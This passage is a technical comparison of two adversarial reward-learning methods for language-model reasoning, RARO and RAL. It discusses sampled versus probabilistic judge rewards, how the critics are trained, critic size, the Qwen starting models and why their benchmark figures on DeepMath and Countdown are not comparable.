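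The most important difference may be how a judgement becomes a reward. In RARO's single-answer version, the policy earned 0 or 1 from one sampled verdict, while RAL uses the judge's probability directly. Suppose right answers have a 51% chance of passing as the expert's and wrong ones 47%. RAL's rewards for right and wrong answers then differ by 0.04 every time. Sampled verdicts give the same difference on average, but each reward is mostly chance, and it would take about 300 right answers and 300 wrong ones for the random error in the comparison to shrink to 0.04. RARO's critic can't easily avoid this, because its verdict depends on the reasoning it happens to write, so finding its true probability would mean sampling many verdicts for each answer.

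The critics also learn differently. RAL's judge trains on labelled examples, and each label directly adjusts its probability. RARO's critic trains by reinforcement learning and gets only a reward for the verdict it sampled. When the policy is right 95% of the time, a right answer comes from the expert 51% of the time and from the policy 49%, so the reward only weakly trains the critic to give the better verdict, "expert".

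However, the policy getting closer to the expert can't fully explain why RARO's single-answer version struggled on DeepMath. The policy solved only 37% of the test problems. If it was about as accurate in training, an ideal critic would have scored right answers 0.73 and wrong ones 0, which is far from guessing. More likely, a critic with 1.5 billion parameters couldn't judge whether an answer to a hard maths problem was right without another answer beside it. A pair makes the task easier because the critic can at least compare the two answers to check whether they agree.

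A larger judge may reduce the need for that help. With judges the same size as its policies, RAL also fell short of the verifier on multiplication and Countdown-Code. RARO used one model as both critic and policy, so its critic was never larger than its policy. Cai and colleagues found that using separate models didn't help, but they didn't try a larger critic.

The starting models also differed. Cai and colleagues deliberately chose Qwen2.5 models, which had not learned to reason at length, while RAL started from the newer Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode switched on. RARO's puzzles, unlike RAL's, always used four numbers and a target of 24, so RARO's 54.4% and RAL's 0.878 aren't comparable.

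The two teams' results agree more closely on open-ended writing. RARO's rewards oscillated on poetry, and RAL's judge went through similar cycles on grant abstracts, although RARO compared pairs of answers and RAL judged single answers.
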